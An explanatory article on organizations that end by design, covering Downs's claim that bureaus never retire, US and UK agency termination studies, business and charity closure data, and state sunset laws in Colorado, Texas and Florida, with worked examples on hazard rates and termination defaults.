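# Sunset clauses, spend-down foundations and organizations that chose to dissolve

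## What it means for an organization to end on purpose

A planned ending is the closure of an organization on terms set in advance. The terms may be a date in a law or charter, a condition such as the completion of a task, or a commitment by the people in charge to stop. Legislatures write sunset clauses, which end a law, agency or programme on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Some donors create limited-life foundations, also called spend-down foundations, which give away all their assets and close by a set date or within a set period. Many private investment funds have a fixed term. Occasionally, the leaders of a campaign disband it because they have won.

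These are exceptions, and the law usually treats organizations as permanent by default. The Delaware Code gives corporations formed in that US state "perpetual succession" unless their certificates of incorporation state a limited duration. Scholars of government long expected public bodies to last as well, though more because of officials' motives than because of the law.

### "Few die and none retire"

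The best-known statement of that expectation comes from the American economist Anthony Downs. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) defines a bureau as a large organization whose members mostly work full time and depend on it for their income, whose managers hire and promote on performance, and whose output has no price set by an outside market. The definition covers the US State Department as well as the Roman Catholic Church and the University of California.

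Downs assumed that officials act from self-interest at least part of the time. He called some of them "climbers", who want power, income and prestige, and others "conservers", who want to keep what they already have. Neither type has an obvious reason to welcome closure. As a bureau ages, on his account, its officials write more rules, widen its functions and care more about preserving its structure than about doing the work well. He wrote that established bureaus rarely die within a given historical era and that "none retire."

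In the book that followed, *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Downs tied this to age, writing that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die". Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, trace the reasoning to the political scientist Herbert Simon and his colleagues, who argued in 1950 that agencies get the power to survive from legislators, clients and other interested groups. If those ties strengthen with time, the oldest agencies should be the safest.

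Herbert Kaufman, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, was more careful than his reputation suggests. The foreword to his *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) describes belief in the "virtual indestructibility" of government organizations as entrenched but supported by little systematic evidence. Kaufman did find that most of the US federal agencies he traced had survived for half a century. But he called the work a pilot investigation and admitted that his selection leaned heavily towards continuity, as *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) points out. Reason's review, *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, nevertheless took his answer to be yes.

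Downs's line about politicians makes two claims that need different evidence, and neither has held up well. The first is about frequency, that "few die", but Lewis (2002) found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that more than half of the US federal agencies created after 1946 were gone by the end of 1997. The second is about age. Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk of termination peaked around an agency's fifth year, whereas Downs's reasoning would put the peak at the start.

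"None retire" is the stronger claim, and those counts barely test it. An agency's officials can fight for it to the last day and still lose to a hostile Congress, and a count of dead agencies would record only that it closed. A counterexample to "none retire" would be an organization whose leaders could have kept it going but closed it anyway. Even if such planned endings turn out to be rare, they can show that organizations don't always try to preserve themselves, though not that self-preservation is weak in general.

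Such a case counts less against Downs himself when the organization is small. His definition requires a bureau to be so large that its highest-ranking members know fewer than half of the others personally, which excludes a foundation with thirty employees. The closure of a small foundation is evidence against the looser popular belief that every organization tries to survive, but much weaker evidence about government departments. Voluntary closure is also more compatible with Downs's theory than with his slogan. One of his types of official, the "zealot", is loyal to a narrow policy and wants power partly to carry it out. A zealot whose policy has won might let the organization close, although Downs doesn't draw that conclusion and his zealots also like power for its own sake.

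### Failure, abolition, merger and dissolution

In a chosen dissolution, the people in charge close an organization that could have gone on. Organizations also end in other ways, and much of the confusion about how long they last comes from counting them all together. An organization fails when it can't continue, usually because it can't pay its debts or find new money. In a forced abolition, somebody with authority over the organization shuts it down against the wishes of the people inside, as a new Republican majority in Congress did in 1995 with the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology. A merger ends the separate organization, but its people and work carry on inside another.

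An organization's ending can fit more than one category. In 1989 Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated savings and loan associations, after a wave of those associations failed. This was a forced abolition caused by failure, but it also resembled a merger because Congress divided the board's regulatory duties among three other bodies. Government agencies seldom close the way a failing shop does, because somebody has to decide to end an agency, however badly it performs.

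Researchers disagree about which changes count as the end of an organization. Lewis left out agencies that had only changed their names or moved whole into a larger body, but he counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and function had all changed, even if its staff and some of its work remained. Boin and colleagues counted every merger and every split as terminations. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, describe a school of research that treats even a new name as a kind of termination, because it marks an act of political control. Their example is the Dutch air traffic agency, which changed its name in 1998 but continued as an organization. They note that researchers disagree about why organizations end and sometimes about whether they have ended at all.

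None of these rules depends on whether the people inside the organization wanted it to end. A death rate based on any of them therefore mixes chosen dissolutions with everything else, and the chosen ones may be a small share of the total.

The RAND paper *Public policy termination* also distinguishes between ending an organization and ending its function. When Congress eliminated the Interstate Commerce Commission, the old federal regulator of railways and trucking, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. When it eliminated the Bureau of Mines, most of the bureau's functions ended too. An organization can also outlast its purpose, unless someone has arranged for it to close when the purpose ends. *The evolution of research on organizational termination* (Lim, 2021) describes the US national centre for leprosy patients, which stayed open long after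 the scientific case for confining them had collapsed. Over the years its mission moved from treatment to research, and many patients refused to leave.

### The parts of a planned ending

Suppose a donor gives a charity $6 million in March 2020 to test private wells for arsenic in one rural county. The charity has five employees and a board of five, and its charter limits its existence to ten years.

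The *trigger* is whatever starts the ending, here the date of 1 March 2030. The donor could have chosen an event instead, such as the testing of the last well. A date is crude, since the work may be half done when it arrives, but nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. An event fits the purpose better, but someone has to judge whether it has happened, for example if forty owners refuse access to their wells.

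The *default* is what happens if nobody acts. Under a *termination default*, the organization ends. For example, a charity closes on 1 March 2030 unless its board votes to extend it. Under a *continuation default*, the same charity carries on past that date unless the board votes to dissolve it.

The choice of default can determine whether a charity closes. Suppose that extending the charity's life and dissolving it each require four votes out of five, and that three members want to continue while two want to stop. Under the termination default, the charity closes because the three can't get a fourth vote to extend it. Under the continuation default, it stays open because the two can't get enough votes to dissolve it. If three votes were enough for either decision, the charity would continue under both defaults, and the default would matter only if the board deadlocked or never met.

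McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, cites a 1972 US statute that makes termination the default for federal advisory committees. A committee ends after two years unless a statute sets another term or somebody formally renews it for two more. Some states kept the sunset review, the evaluation held before a sunset date, but dropped the automatic termination. McMurtry regards those laws as lacking a key element of a true sunset law. Under them, an agency stays in place if the legislature ignores the evaluation.

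*Extension power* is the authority to postpone or cancel the ending. In the charity, it might belong to the board, the donor, a court or nobody. The drafter also has to decide how many votes an extension requires, how long it lasts and whether it can be repeated. A termination default with a generous extension power can be the weaker arrangement in practice, because a charity whose board renews it every two years by a show of hands is in effect perpetual.

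The *assets* are the charity's remaining money, its testing equipment and ten years of records. Not counting investment returns, spending $550,000 a year would leave $500,000 at the end date to pay for closing. At $650,000 a year, the money would run out in the spring of 2029, about nine months early. At $400,000 a year, $2 million would remain on the last day, which would give anyone who wants an extension a good argument. The rate of spending is therefore part of the plan, whether or not the charter mentions it. The charter should also name who receives whatever remains, since people may be less keen to close an organization while they are still quarrelling over its property.

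The charity's five staff members know the date their jobs end. If the chemist leaves in 2028, the work may stop long before the charity closes.

*Wind-up* is the period in which a closing organization settles its debts, disposes of its assets and releases its staff. It takes time, so if the charity must dissolve by 1 March 2030, the last well test probably has to happen in the autumn of 2029. It also takes money. Carpenter and Lewis list job counselling, relocation help and severance pay among the short-term costs of closing a US agency, along with spending to win over the agency's supporters. They found that federal agencies were less likely to be terminated when the deficit was high, which fits the idea that politicians short of cash put off closures they can't afford. But the pattern may not hold generally. Of the later studies that Kuipers and colleagues compare, one found that budget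 pressure raised the risk of termination and two found no significant effect.

Finally, a dissolved organization may have a *successor body*, another organization that takes over its functions, assets, staff or duties. The county health department, for example, might accept the charity's records and retest the worst wells each year. Not every organization needs a successor, but if people still depend on the work, the lack of one is a reason not to close.

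### Three routes to dissolution

With the parts in place, the charity can reach its end by any of three routes.

An organization may end because its money runs out. This counts as planned only if somebody chose the rate of spending with that end in mind; otherwise it is a failure. Suppose a charity's charter set no end date, but its board spent a tenth of the original gift each year. The charity would stop when the account was empty, even if the board voted to continue. The weakness of this method is that a new donor could refill the account.

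An organization can also close because a rule made earlier ends its legal authority to operate, regardless of how much money it has. Nobody has to make a new decision when the rule takes effect. Whoever has the power to extend that authority can still do so, and if the rule is statutory, the legislature can always amend it.

On the third route, the people in charge close the organization because they said they would, even though they have the money and the legal right to continue. Nothing compels them except the promise and perhaps the embarrassment of breaking it in public. This route bears most directly on Downs's claim that none retire.

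Real cases combine them. McMurtry notes that the most common way to enforce a sunset law is to end a programme's budget authority after a specified time, so the legal trigger works by cutting off the money. A foundation may have a closing date in its deed, trustees who spend on schedule to meet it, and a last director who turns away new gifts. If it closes on time, it's hard to tell which of the three was responsible without knowing what happened when one of them came under pressure.

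A sunset clause does not by itself end an organization. Boin and colleagues studied 63 federal organizations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term. The 11 with a sunset clause still lasted an average of 21.6 years, compared with 29.8 for the rest.

### Imposing an end date and accepting one

A legislature can limit a licensing board to six years without the board's members choosing to end it. They may spend all six years lobbying for renewal, and if they lose, the records will show an agency that closed on schedule. McMurtry cites a study that lists intensive lobbying by vested interests among the reasons some states stopped using their sunset laws. An imposed date can show whether the legislature is stronger than the agency and its allies, but it reveals little about whether anyone inside the agency was willing to stop.

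The people who run an organization decide whether to accept its ending. They show they have accepted it when they have the votes, money or allies to continue and choose not to. A charity whose board closes it on the planned date with $2 million in the bank has accepted its ending in a sense that a bankrupt one has not.

Choosing an end date and accepting one set by others can overlap. People who take a job at a temporary agency know when it is due to end, and some of them may come to agree with the date. Over time, one person's choice can also become a limit that others have to accept. The donor in the invented example chose the ten-year limit freely, but by 2030 the board may consist entirely of people who never met the donor. They will have to decide for themselves whether to accept the limit or look for a way around it.

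DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, thought an outsider could make acceptance more likely, and proposed giving agencies enough internal incentive to evaluate their own programmes and end the deficient ones. The decision would then move to insiders, who know most about whether the work is still worth doing but also have the most to lose by saying that it isn't.

An insider's willingness to close an organization is not enough either. In the late 1930s William O. Douglas, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, proposed to President Roosevelt that every agency be abolished within ten years of its creation, because he feared that industries would otherwise capture their regulators. The rule would have required his own agency, created in 1934, to close by 1944. By Douglas's account, Roosevelt would roar with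 delight at the idea but never acted on it.

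## How often agencies, charities and firms close, and how often by choice

Roosevelt never adopted Douglas's ten-year limit, but many of his agencies didn't last much longer than that. Of the 63 federal bodies from his first term that Boin and colleagues traced, 54% lasted no more than 12 years, and only 16 still existed in 2007. Kaufman's count, which people usually cite as evidence that government is permanent, had very different results.

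### Two counts of US agencies

Kaufman compared the bodies inside the US executive departments in 1923 and 1973. He is usually cited as finding that 148 of the 175 bodies that existed in 1923, or about 85%, still existed in 1973. Boin and colleagues write that 15% had disappeared, which looks incompatible with Lewis's figure of 27 out of 421, or about 6%.

Both versions fit the same 27 endings. Dividing 27 by the 175 bodies that existed in 1923 gives 15%. The total of 421 appears to include another 246 bodies that were created after 1923 and still existed in 1973. Kaufman listed these newer bodies only if they had survived, so they couldn't have added to the endings, and 15% is the fairer figure.

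The same method left out short-lived bodies. If Congress created a bureau in 1930 and abolished it in 1950, the bureau would be on neither of Kaufman's lists. About 34 of Roosevelt's 63 bodies had come and gone by the late 1940s, so a comparison of 1923 with 1973 would have missed them all. This is the main reason for the bias towards continuity that Kaufman admitted. He also looked only at executive departments, leaving out the independent agencies, which may be easier to abolish. Boin and colleagues point out that many of the bodies he studied did work that any state needs done.

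Lewis followed agencies from their creation instead. He used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of terminated agencies, to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He counted each agency equally, however long it lasted, and left out advisory commissions, educational and research bodies, and offices too small for the directory.

His abstract and text both say that 62% of these agencies had ended, and the text gives the number as 251. But 251 is 59% of 426, which is the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article. Lewis doesn't explain the gap. This is a guess, but he may have mistakenly divided by 403, the number of agencies in his models after he removes the temporary ones, which gives 62%. The safer figure is 59%, and his conclusion that more than half had ended holds either way.

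Part of the gap between 15% and 59% comes from how each author defined an ending. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) quotes Kaufman's definition, under which a body survived as long as it kept its organizational boundaries without interruption. Under Lewis's rule, an agency could end even if its staff and some of its work carried on, so many reorganizations count as endings. For example, the Council on Economic Policy began in 1973 and was absorbed into a new Economic Policy Board a year later. The National Biological Service ended as a separate agency in 1995, but most of its people and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. Both count as endings, although the government kept doing the work.

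### How the risk changes with age

A figure such as 59% also depends on how long the researcher tracked the agencies. An agency created in 1946 had 51 years to end before Lewis's data stopped, while one created in 1995 had two. Statisticians call agencies still operating at the cut-off "censored", because the data don't show how long they lasted.

The hazard rate deals with this problem. It is the chance that an organization ends in a given period, given that it has survived until then. If T is the age at which an organization ends, the hazard at age t is the limit, as the interval Δt shrinks to zero, of

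Pr(t ≤ T < t + Δt, given that T ≥ t) / Δt

With yearly data, the hazard is the number of organizations that end during a year divided by the number operating at its start. If 10 of 100 charities close in the first year and 9 close in the second, the hazard is 10% in both years, because only 90 charities were left at the start of the second.

Lewis's data record 251 endings over 6,550 agency-years (one agency observed for one year), an average rate of about 3.8% a year. If that rate stayed constant, half of a group of new agencies would be gone in about 18 years, and only 14% would last fifty. For 85% to last fifty years, as in Kaufman's group, the rate would have to be about 0.3% a year, less than a tenth as high.

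The hazard may change as an agency ages, though. Downs's argument about ties to clients and legislators implies that it falls. Some theories of agency design imply that it rises, because the politicians who create an agency protect it well at first, but their coalition gradually breaks up.

Carpenter and Lewis proposed that an agency's risk of being ended rises and then falls. In their model, a politician learns about an agency mainly from rare events, most of them bad, such as a scandal or a safety disaster. Ending an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, so it makes sense to wait for more evidence. When an agency is new, there is too little evidence to act on. Within a few years, politicians have seen enough to identify the worst agencies and end them, and those that remain have mostly caused little trouble. This account fits the peak in risk that Carpenter and Lewis found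 at five years, using the same data that Lewis had used earlier.

A risk that rises and then falls fits other accounts too. Carpenter and Lewis themselves note that an agency might lose its founding coalition and then slowly build a new one, which would produce the same pattern. The hazard for a group can also fall without any single agency becoming safer, because the fragile ones tend to end first. If 100 fragile agencies each have a 20% chance of ending every year and 100 sturdy ones each have a 2% chance, the hazard for the whole group is 11% in the first year. Ten years later most of the fragile agencies have gone, and the hazard for the remainder is about 4%. A falling hazard is therefore weak evidence for Downs's view that agencies entrench themselves as they age.

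The estimated peak is somewhat uncertain. In his 2002 article, Lewis called his graphs of the hazard inconclusive and chose a statistical model that didn't require him to know the hazard's shape. The later paper tested the shape directly and found strong evidence of a peak. If that finding is right, it explains a little more of Kaufman's result, because many of the bodies on his 1923 list were already past the age of highest risk when he began counting.

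### Who ends agencies, and why

Politics accounts for much of the risk in Lewis's study. An agency's risk of closing was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created, so a 3% chance of closing in a given year would become 5%. The risk was also about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because the agency's defenders then had no branch of government from which to block its closure. It more than tripled when control of both passed from one party to the other.

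Some other differences have little to do with hostility. An agency's risk of ending was about two and a half times as high in wartime, when presidents rearrange the government to mobilize. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those that rested on an executive order, which a later president can withdraw without Congress.

The idea that hostile successors close agencies fits Roosevelt's agencies less well. Boin and colleagues found that a Democratic president and Congress had abolished 83% of those that had ended. The agencies that closed early never faced a Republican president or a Republican-controlled Congress. Eight of the 63 were relief organizations, set up to help people through the Depression, and these lasted 8.1 years on average, compared with 31.3 for the rest. Some may have been temporary and closed when the emergency ended, but the averages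 don't distinguish an agency that had finished its work from one that had lost its funding or its functions to a rival.

UK executive agencies that missed their performance targets were at no higher risk of termination between 1989 and 2012, according to *The Politics of Agency Death* (James and colleagues, 2015). These agencies are semi-separate units that carry out government work under a minister. Ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. The replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to be terminated.

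The result doesn't prove that performance is irrelevant, because official targets can be a poor measure of whether an agency does its job. But it does make it hard to take a high closure rate as a sign that governments are good at closing agencies that have served their purpose. Kuipers and colleagues report that 109 of the 153 agencies (71%) ended within 23 years, and suspect that the definition of an ending exaggerated the number. A name change alone didn't count, but the end of an agency's governance structure did, meaning the defined roles of its managers and the arrangements for holding them to account. Greasley and Hanretty did count name changes and reorganizations and still got a lower figure, 58%, over a period of the same length, so the definition can't be the only reason such results differ.

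Of these studies, Lewis's comes closest to counting chosen endings, because his models include a control variable for agencies designed to be temporary, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, which sold the assets of failed savings and loan associations. Comparing his results with and without these agencies shows that 18 of the 20 had ended by the end of 1997. Their hazard, the rate at which surviving agencies ended, was three to four times that of other agencies with similar characteristics.

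That is encouraging for anyone who wants an agency to be temporary, though 20 is a small number. The 18 planned endings were only about 7% of the 251 terminations, and that figure reflects only what the founders intended. Some of the 18 may have outlasted their original date, or fought to stay open and lost, and a few of the other 233 may have closed with their leaders' full agreement.

### Firms

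Lewis's 59% figure is evidence against the common view that government agencies, unlike businesses, last forever. Comparing agencies with companies overall is harder, because a reorganized agency may be counted as dead while a reorganized company usually isn't. Glor (2013) wrote in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* that researchers had not established a normal mortality rate for organizations.

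Between 1950 and 2009, mergers and acquisitions ended far more publicly traded North American companies than liquidation did. Such a sale isn't a chosen dissolution, even though the company has often done well and its owners may have been delighted to sell.

Data on small firms are more useful for distinguishing closure from failure. In *Redefining Business Success* (2003), Brian Headd, an economist at the US Small Business Administration, used Census Bureau data that included a survey of owners. He found that about half of new US firms with employees survived beyond four years, and that owners described about a third of closed businesses as successful when they closed. An owner might have retired, sold a viable business or carried out a planned exit.

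Headd's figure of one third is probably the best available estimate of how often a business ends without failing, but it isn't quite the share that ended by choice. It relies on owners' judgement after the event, and people may prefer to remember a success. It can include businesses that carried on under a buyer. It can also miss owners who chose to close, such as one who closes a mediocre shop to take a better-paid job but wouldn't call the shop a success.

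British company law distinguishes solvent from insolvent liquidations. In a members' voluntary liquidation, the directors must formally declare that the company can pay all its debts within twelve months. An insolvent company goes through a creditors' voluntary liquidation instead. Shareholders vote for the liquidation in both cases, so a company in "voluntary" liquidation could not necessarily have continued. Counting only members' voluntary liquidations would still miss many companies that chose to close, because a small company with no debts can apply to come off the register, which is cheaper than hiring a liquidator.

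### Charities

For charities, even the number of closures is uncertain. In 2011 the US Internal Revenue Service announced that about 275,000 organizations had lost their tax exemption because they hadn't filed the required returns for three years in a row. It believed most were already defunct. Many had presumably stopped work years earlier, so the date an organization lost its exemption was a poor guide to when it had closed.

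Data on why charities close is even harder to find. A larger US charity that dissolves has to tell the tax authorities what it did with its assets and who received them, but not why it closed. The register for England and Wales records whether a charity has ceased to exist, stopped operating or merged. A charity that had cured the disease it was set up to fight, one that had lost its only grant and a limited-life foundation that had closed on schedule could all be listed as having ceased to exist. Neither system can therefore show what share of charities closed because they had completed their mission.

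The table lists the counts. The percentages shouldn't be ranked against each other because they cover different periods and use different definitions of an ending.

| Population | Period | Share ended | Share ended by choice | What the source cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies in US executive departments in 1923 (Kaufman) | 1923–1973 | 15% (27 of 175) | Unknown | Bodies that began and ended between the two dates; independent agencies |
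| New US federal agencies (Lewis) | 1946–1997 | 59% (251 of 426) | Unknown; 18 of the 251 were temporary by design | Whether insiders accepted the ending; how long the survivors will last |
| Federal bodies from Roosevelt's first term (Boin and colleagues) | 1933–2007 | 75% (47 of 63) | Unknown | Whether a body had finished its work; whether the pattern holds outside the New Deal |
| UK executive agencies (James and colleagues) | 1989–2012 | 71% (109 of 153) | Unknown | How many endings were only reorganizations |
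| New US firms with employees (Headd) | 1990s | About half within roughly four years | About a third of closed businesses were successful, by the owners' account | Whether the owner could have continued; whether a buyer kept the business going |
| US tax-exempt organizations that stopped filing (Internal Revenue Service) | Announced in 2011 | About 275,000 removed; no closure rate | Unknown | When or why each one closed, or whether it had closed at all |

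## State sunset laws: agencies that expire unless the legislature renews them

Most of the agencies in those counts had no expiry date. In 1976 Colorado's legislature set expiry dates for many of the boards that license trades and professions, so that they would close unless the legislature renewed them. By 1981, 36 states, including Colorado, had adopted such laws, according to Mark Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (1994).

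The campaigners behind these laws wanted better oversight of agencies more than smaller government. Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group, had promoted sunset laws since 1976 and later surveyed the states that had them. Its report, *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982), described automatic termination as a way to force legislators to evaluate agencies, a task they had mostly neglected because they preferred making new laws to checking on old ones. On this view, improving an agency through the threat of closure was as much a success as closing it.

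### Colorado's procedure

*The Sunset Process* (2026), from the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services, sets out the current steps for an agency such as a licensing board due to expire in 2028.

A termination schedule in state law sets the date. During 2027 a research office in the Department of Regulatory Agencies evaluates the board. By 15 October the office must report on whether the board should continue and how its governing law should change. The legislature's lawyers then draft a bill from the recommendations.

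In 2028 a House of Representatives committee takes over, because the House handles even years and the Senate odd ones. The committee must hold a public hearing, at which the research office, if it wants the board to continue, must show that the public needs the regulation. The committee can then introduce a bill to renew the board, with or without changes. If it does nothing, the board expires.

In Colorado, a renewal bill can cover only one agency, so legislators can't save a weak board by putting it in the same bill as a popular one. The bill otherwise goes through the legislature like any other, and it can extend the agency's life by at most 15 years. A new agency gets at most ten years before it needs renewal. Douglas proposed the same ten-year limit to Roosevelt, but without the option to renew.

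If no bill passes, the board has one more year to wind up its affairs. It keeps working during that year, but it must refund part of the fee for any licence it issues then that would run past the year's end. The year protects people who depend on the board, and presumably also gives the board's supporters another legislative session to save it.

Colorado's sunset process doesn't cover the state's principal departments or basic functions such as collecting taxes. It applies to advisory committees on different terms. They expire on their sunset date with no wind-up year, but once a committee has passed its first sunset date, the legislature can continue it indefinitely. The committee then remains in place unless the legislature ends it.

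### The Texas commission

Texas passed its own act in 1977 and gave the job of evaluating agencies to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, which legislators control. Ten of its 12 members are legislators and two are members of the public, and it employs about 30 staff. In Colorado, by contrast, the research office belongs to the same department as most of the boards it evaluates.

A Texas review usually takes three to eight months. The agency first submits a report on its own problems, and the commission's staff then interview people, study the agency's performance and publish recommendations. The commission holds a public hearing and typically votes about a month later on whether to continue or abolish the agency. Its decisions go into a bill, which usually renews the agency for 12 years. If the bill fails, the agency keeps its full authority for one year, after which another state agency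 receives its property and records.

The Texas law is broader than Colorado's, with 131 agencies now scheduled for review over 12 years. A few of them, including river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution, go through the review but can't be abolished by it. Unlike most of the agencies it reviews, the commission continues unless the legislature passes a bill to abolish it, which it can do at any session.

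### What reversing the default does

Ignoring veto overrides, a state law normally needs the approval of both chambers of the legislature and the governor. Suppose that each of the three supports a certain agency with probability 0.8, independently of the others.

Under a sunset law, the agency survives only if all three agree to renew it:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

Under a continuation default, it ends only if all three agree to abolish it:

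0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

The agency has the same support either way, but its chance of closing rises from 0.8% without the sunset law to 48.8% with it. If the three actors faced this choice every 12 years, the agency would last about 1,500 years on average without the law and 25 years with it. The difference comes entirely from the 48% of cases in which the actors disagree, because the default does not matter when they are unanimous.

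Florida's trucking law lapsed after a disagreement of this kind. The state had regulated trucking within its borders since 1929. New firms paid $500 to apply and had to prove that their service was needed. Established carriers agreed on rates, which the state's Public Service Commission approved. The law was due to expire on 1 July 1980, and committees in both chambers spent about a year reviewing it. The House committee concluded that supporters had failed to show that the public needed the controls.

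The Florida Trucking Association lobbied hard against total deregulation. The two chambers passed different bills, and the House never appointed its members to the conference committee that would have reconciled them, so the controls expired on schedule. If the controls had continued by default, the same failure to agree would have left the 1929 system in place.

Both chambers had come to see the lapse as an acceptable result, so it wasn't purely an accident. But because the law expired by default, the truckers needed a majority in both chambers and the governor's signature to keep it, whereas they could have kept an ordinary law by blocking a repeal bill in one chamber. The lapse ended the Public Service Commission's regulation of trucking, but the commission itself survived. Separate legislation moved the enforcement of truck safety rules to the state's transport department. About nine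 months later, a Florida Chamber of Commerce survey found that no more than 10% of respondents thought deregulation had had a negative effect.

### Why legislatures renew more often than the model predicts

Actual sunset laws close far fewer agencies than the 48.8% in the calculation, partly because the three actors don't decide independently. They read the same evaluation, hear from the same lobbyists and may belong to the same party. If they always took the same side, an agency with a 0.8 chance of support would survive 80% of the time under either default. Most real cases probably fall between full agreement and full independence.

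Support for renewal can also change before the vote. In the model, an actor who dislikes the agency in its current form votes to let it expire, but a real senator can offer to vote for renewal in exchange for changes to the agency, and the renewal bill is a convenient place to make them. Some disagreements that would end an agency in the model therefore lead to an amendment instead. Agencies can also build support before their expiration date. *Agency Heads Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas USA* (1997) suggests that agencies with more influence and a stronger constituency can easily resist change.

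Sunset laws can also end agencies that legislators want to keep. A renewal bill that everybody supports can die because the session ends before the final vote, and two chambers that both want to keep an agency may fail to agree on how to reform it. This risk may be one reason legislatures are cautious about which agencies they subject to sunset laws.

### The record

Stephens reports that states reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies under sunset laws between 1976 and 1981, starting with 15 in the first year and reaching 500 in the last. They terminated almost one in five and modified about one in three. They kept fewer than half with little or no change, and many of those were in one state that renewed a very large number of agencies unchanged. Common Cause, which advocated these laws, got its figures from the officials who ran the reviews, but officials can less easily exaggerate a count of terminations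 than the benefits of the reviews.

The pace then seems to have dropped sharply. Daniels cites the same survey for a total of 271 terminations by 1982, and a later survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney, in *Sunset* (1990), for a total of more than 325 by January 1989. If the two counts are comparable, states closed about 45 agencies a year in the first six years and fewer than ten a year in the next seven. Different researchers collected the counts, so the comparison may be inexact, but the gap is too large to ignore.

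Closure counts also leave out the agencies a state creates. Kearney found that Florida had terminated 90 agencies since 1978 and created 104. A sunset law doesn't limit new agencies, and a legislature may find it easier to create one if the bill includes an expiry date.

By the time of Kearney's survey, 12 states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Some had used them heavily, with Illinois closing 50 agencies and Arkansas 28. Kearney found that all those states except Illinois had legislatures with little capacity to review agencies. Their members were often part-time and had few professional staff. Early on, Alabama's legislature had scheduled more reviews than it could seriously carry out.

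Delaware and Nevada were among the 12 states that gave up their sunset laws, but both were running reviews again in the 2010s. South Carolina ended its programme later, in 1998, after finding that the reviews cost much more than they brought in, as the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) describes. Florida repealed its law in 2011.

Texas still conducts sunset reviews, and the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* gives totals since 1977. In 603 reviews of agencies and programmes, the state abolished 42 outright and another 54 whose functions it transferred or consolidated. For example, it closed the Texas Lottery Commission but moved the lottery to another agency. About 7% of reviews therefore ended in outright abolition, or 16% with the transfers and consolidations. If an agency needed the support of three independent actors to survive,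 each would have to support it about 98% of the time for it to survive 93% of its reviews.

More recent figures from other states vary widely. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected 505 reviews from 11 states, mostly from the decade before they wrote. The states let 104 (21%) of the boards or laws expire, but 79 of those were in Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio the share is 11%, and four of the 11 states closed nothing.

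These rates are easier to compare as expected lifetimes. If a share *r* of agencies ends at each review, an agency goes through 1/*r* reviews on average, including the one that closes it. With one review every 12 years, its expected life is 12/*r* years.

| Record | Share ended per review | Expected life at a 12-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
| States with sunset laws, 1976–1981 (Stephens) | Almost 20% | Just over 60 years |
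| Eleven states (Baugus and Bose) | 21% (104 of 505) | 58 years |
| The same states without Ohio | 11% (25 of 231) | 111 years |
| Texas, abolished outright (Texas Sunset Advisory Commission) | 7% (42 of 603) | 172 years |
| Texas, including agencies whose functions moved | 16% (96 of 603) | 75 years |

The lifetimes restate the rates and are not forecasts. They assume the same risk at every review, although the risk seems to have fallen after the early years. They also leave out agencies that a legislature closed by ordinary bill between reviews. The Texas figures include reviews of bodies that the process can't abolish, which makes the lifetimes look longer.

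Even so, these figures suggest that sunset laws do not make agencies short-lived. The new federal agencies Lewis studied, most of which had no expiry date, ended at an average rate of about 3.8% a year. The higher Texas figure, 16% every 12 years, works out at about 1.4% a year. A hostile president seems to have been a greater danger to a federal agency than a sunset date was to a Texas one, although federal and state agencies differ in many ways and Lewis counted many reorganizations as endings.

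### Who defends a licensing board

Many of the agencies under review license an occupation. The people a licensing board regulates are often its strongest defenders, because a board that decides who may practise can keep out competitors as well as impose burdens.

Suppose a board's entry rules raise the income of each of its 2,000 licence holders by $3,000 a year and cost each of a million households $6 a year. The gain and the loss each total $6 million a year. A licence holder has good reason to spend a day at the board's sunset hearing and to pay for a lobbyist, but hardly anyone will do the same to save $6, and most households won't know about the hearing.

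Stephens found that early sunset hearings drew an average of 25 people or fewer in 70% of the states surveyed. A third of the officials who answered said they heard only from licensed professionals. The officials cited pressure from professional associations as the main reason legislators rejected evaluators' recommendations. In *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976‐1981*, March (1982) also judged that state's process vulnerable to special interest groups, although he thought it had eventually become cost-effective.

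Florida's truckers had the same incentives and still lost. One difference may be that their customers were often businesses, which shipped enough freight to notice the price. The industry was also less united than its association. The head of one trucking company had opposed a partial reform that would have left existing firms semi-regulated, but welcomed complete deregulation.

### How the reviews became routine

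Several of the agencies that Texas abolished in its early sunset reviews were already inactive, so nobody had much reason to defend them. Once a state has closed such agencies, the next round of reviews has fewer obvious candidates, and the remaining agencies know from experience what the evaluators will ask.

Among the states that gave Stephens figures, a sunset review took a median of 500 staff hours and cost nearly $12,000 on average. Half of the states with sunset laws complained that the reviews took too much time. For a part-time legislature, renewing a board with a few amendments is a reasonable way to get through the list.

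Many legislators still value sunset laws, and Baugus and Bose explain this in terms of bargaining power. After a legislature creates an agency, the governor runs it from day to day, and the agency tends to drift towards what the governor wants. The legislature can threaten to cut the agency's budget, but the agency often sits inside a large department, and few people will believe a threat to defund the whole department over one small agency. A sunset date gives legislators a more believable threat against that agency alone.

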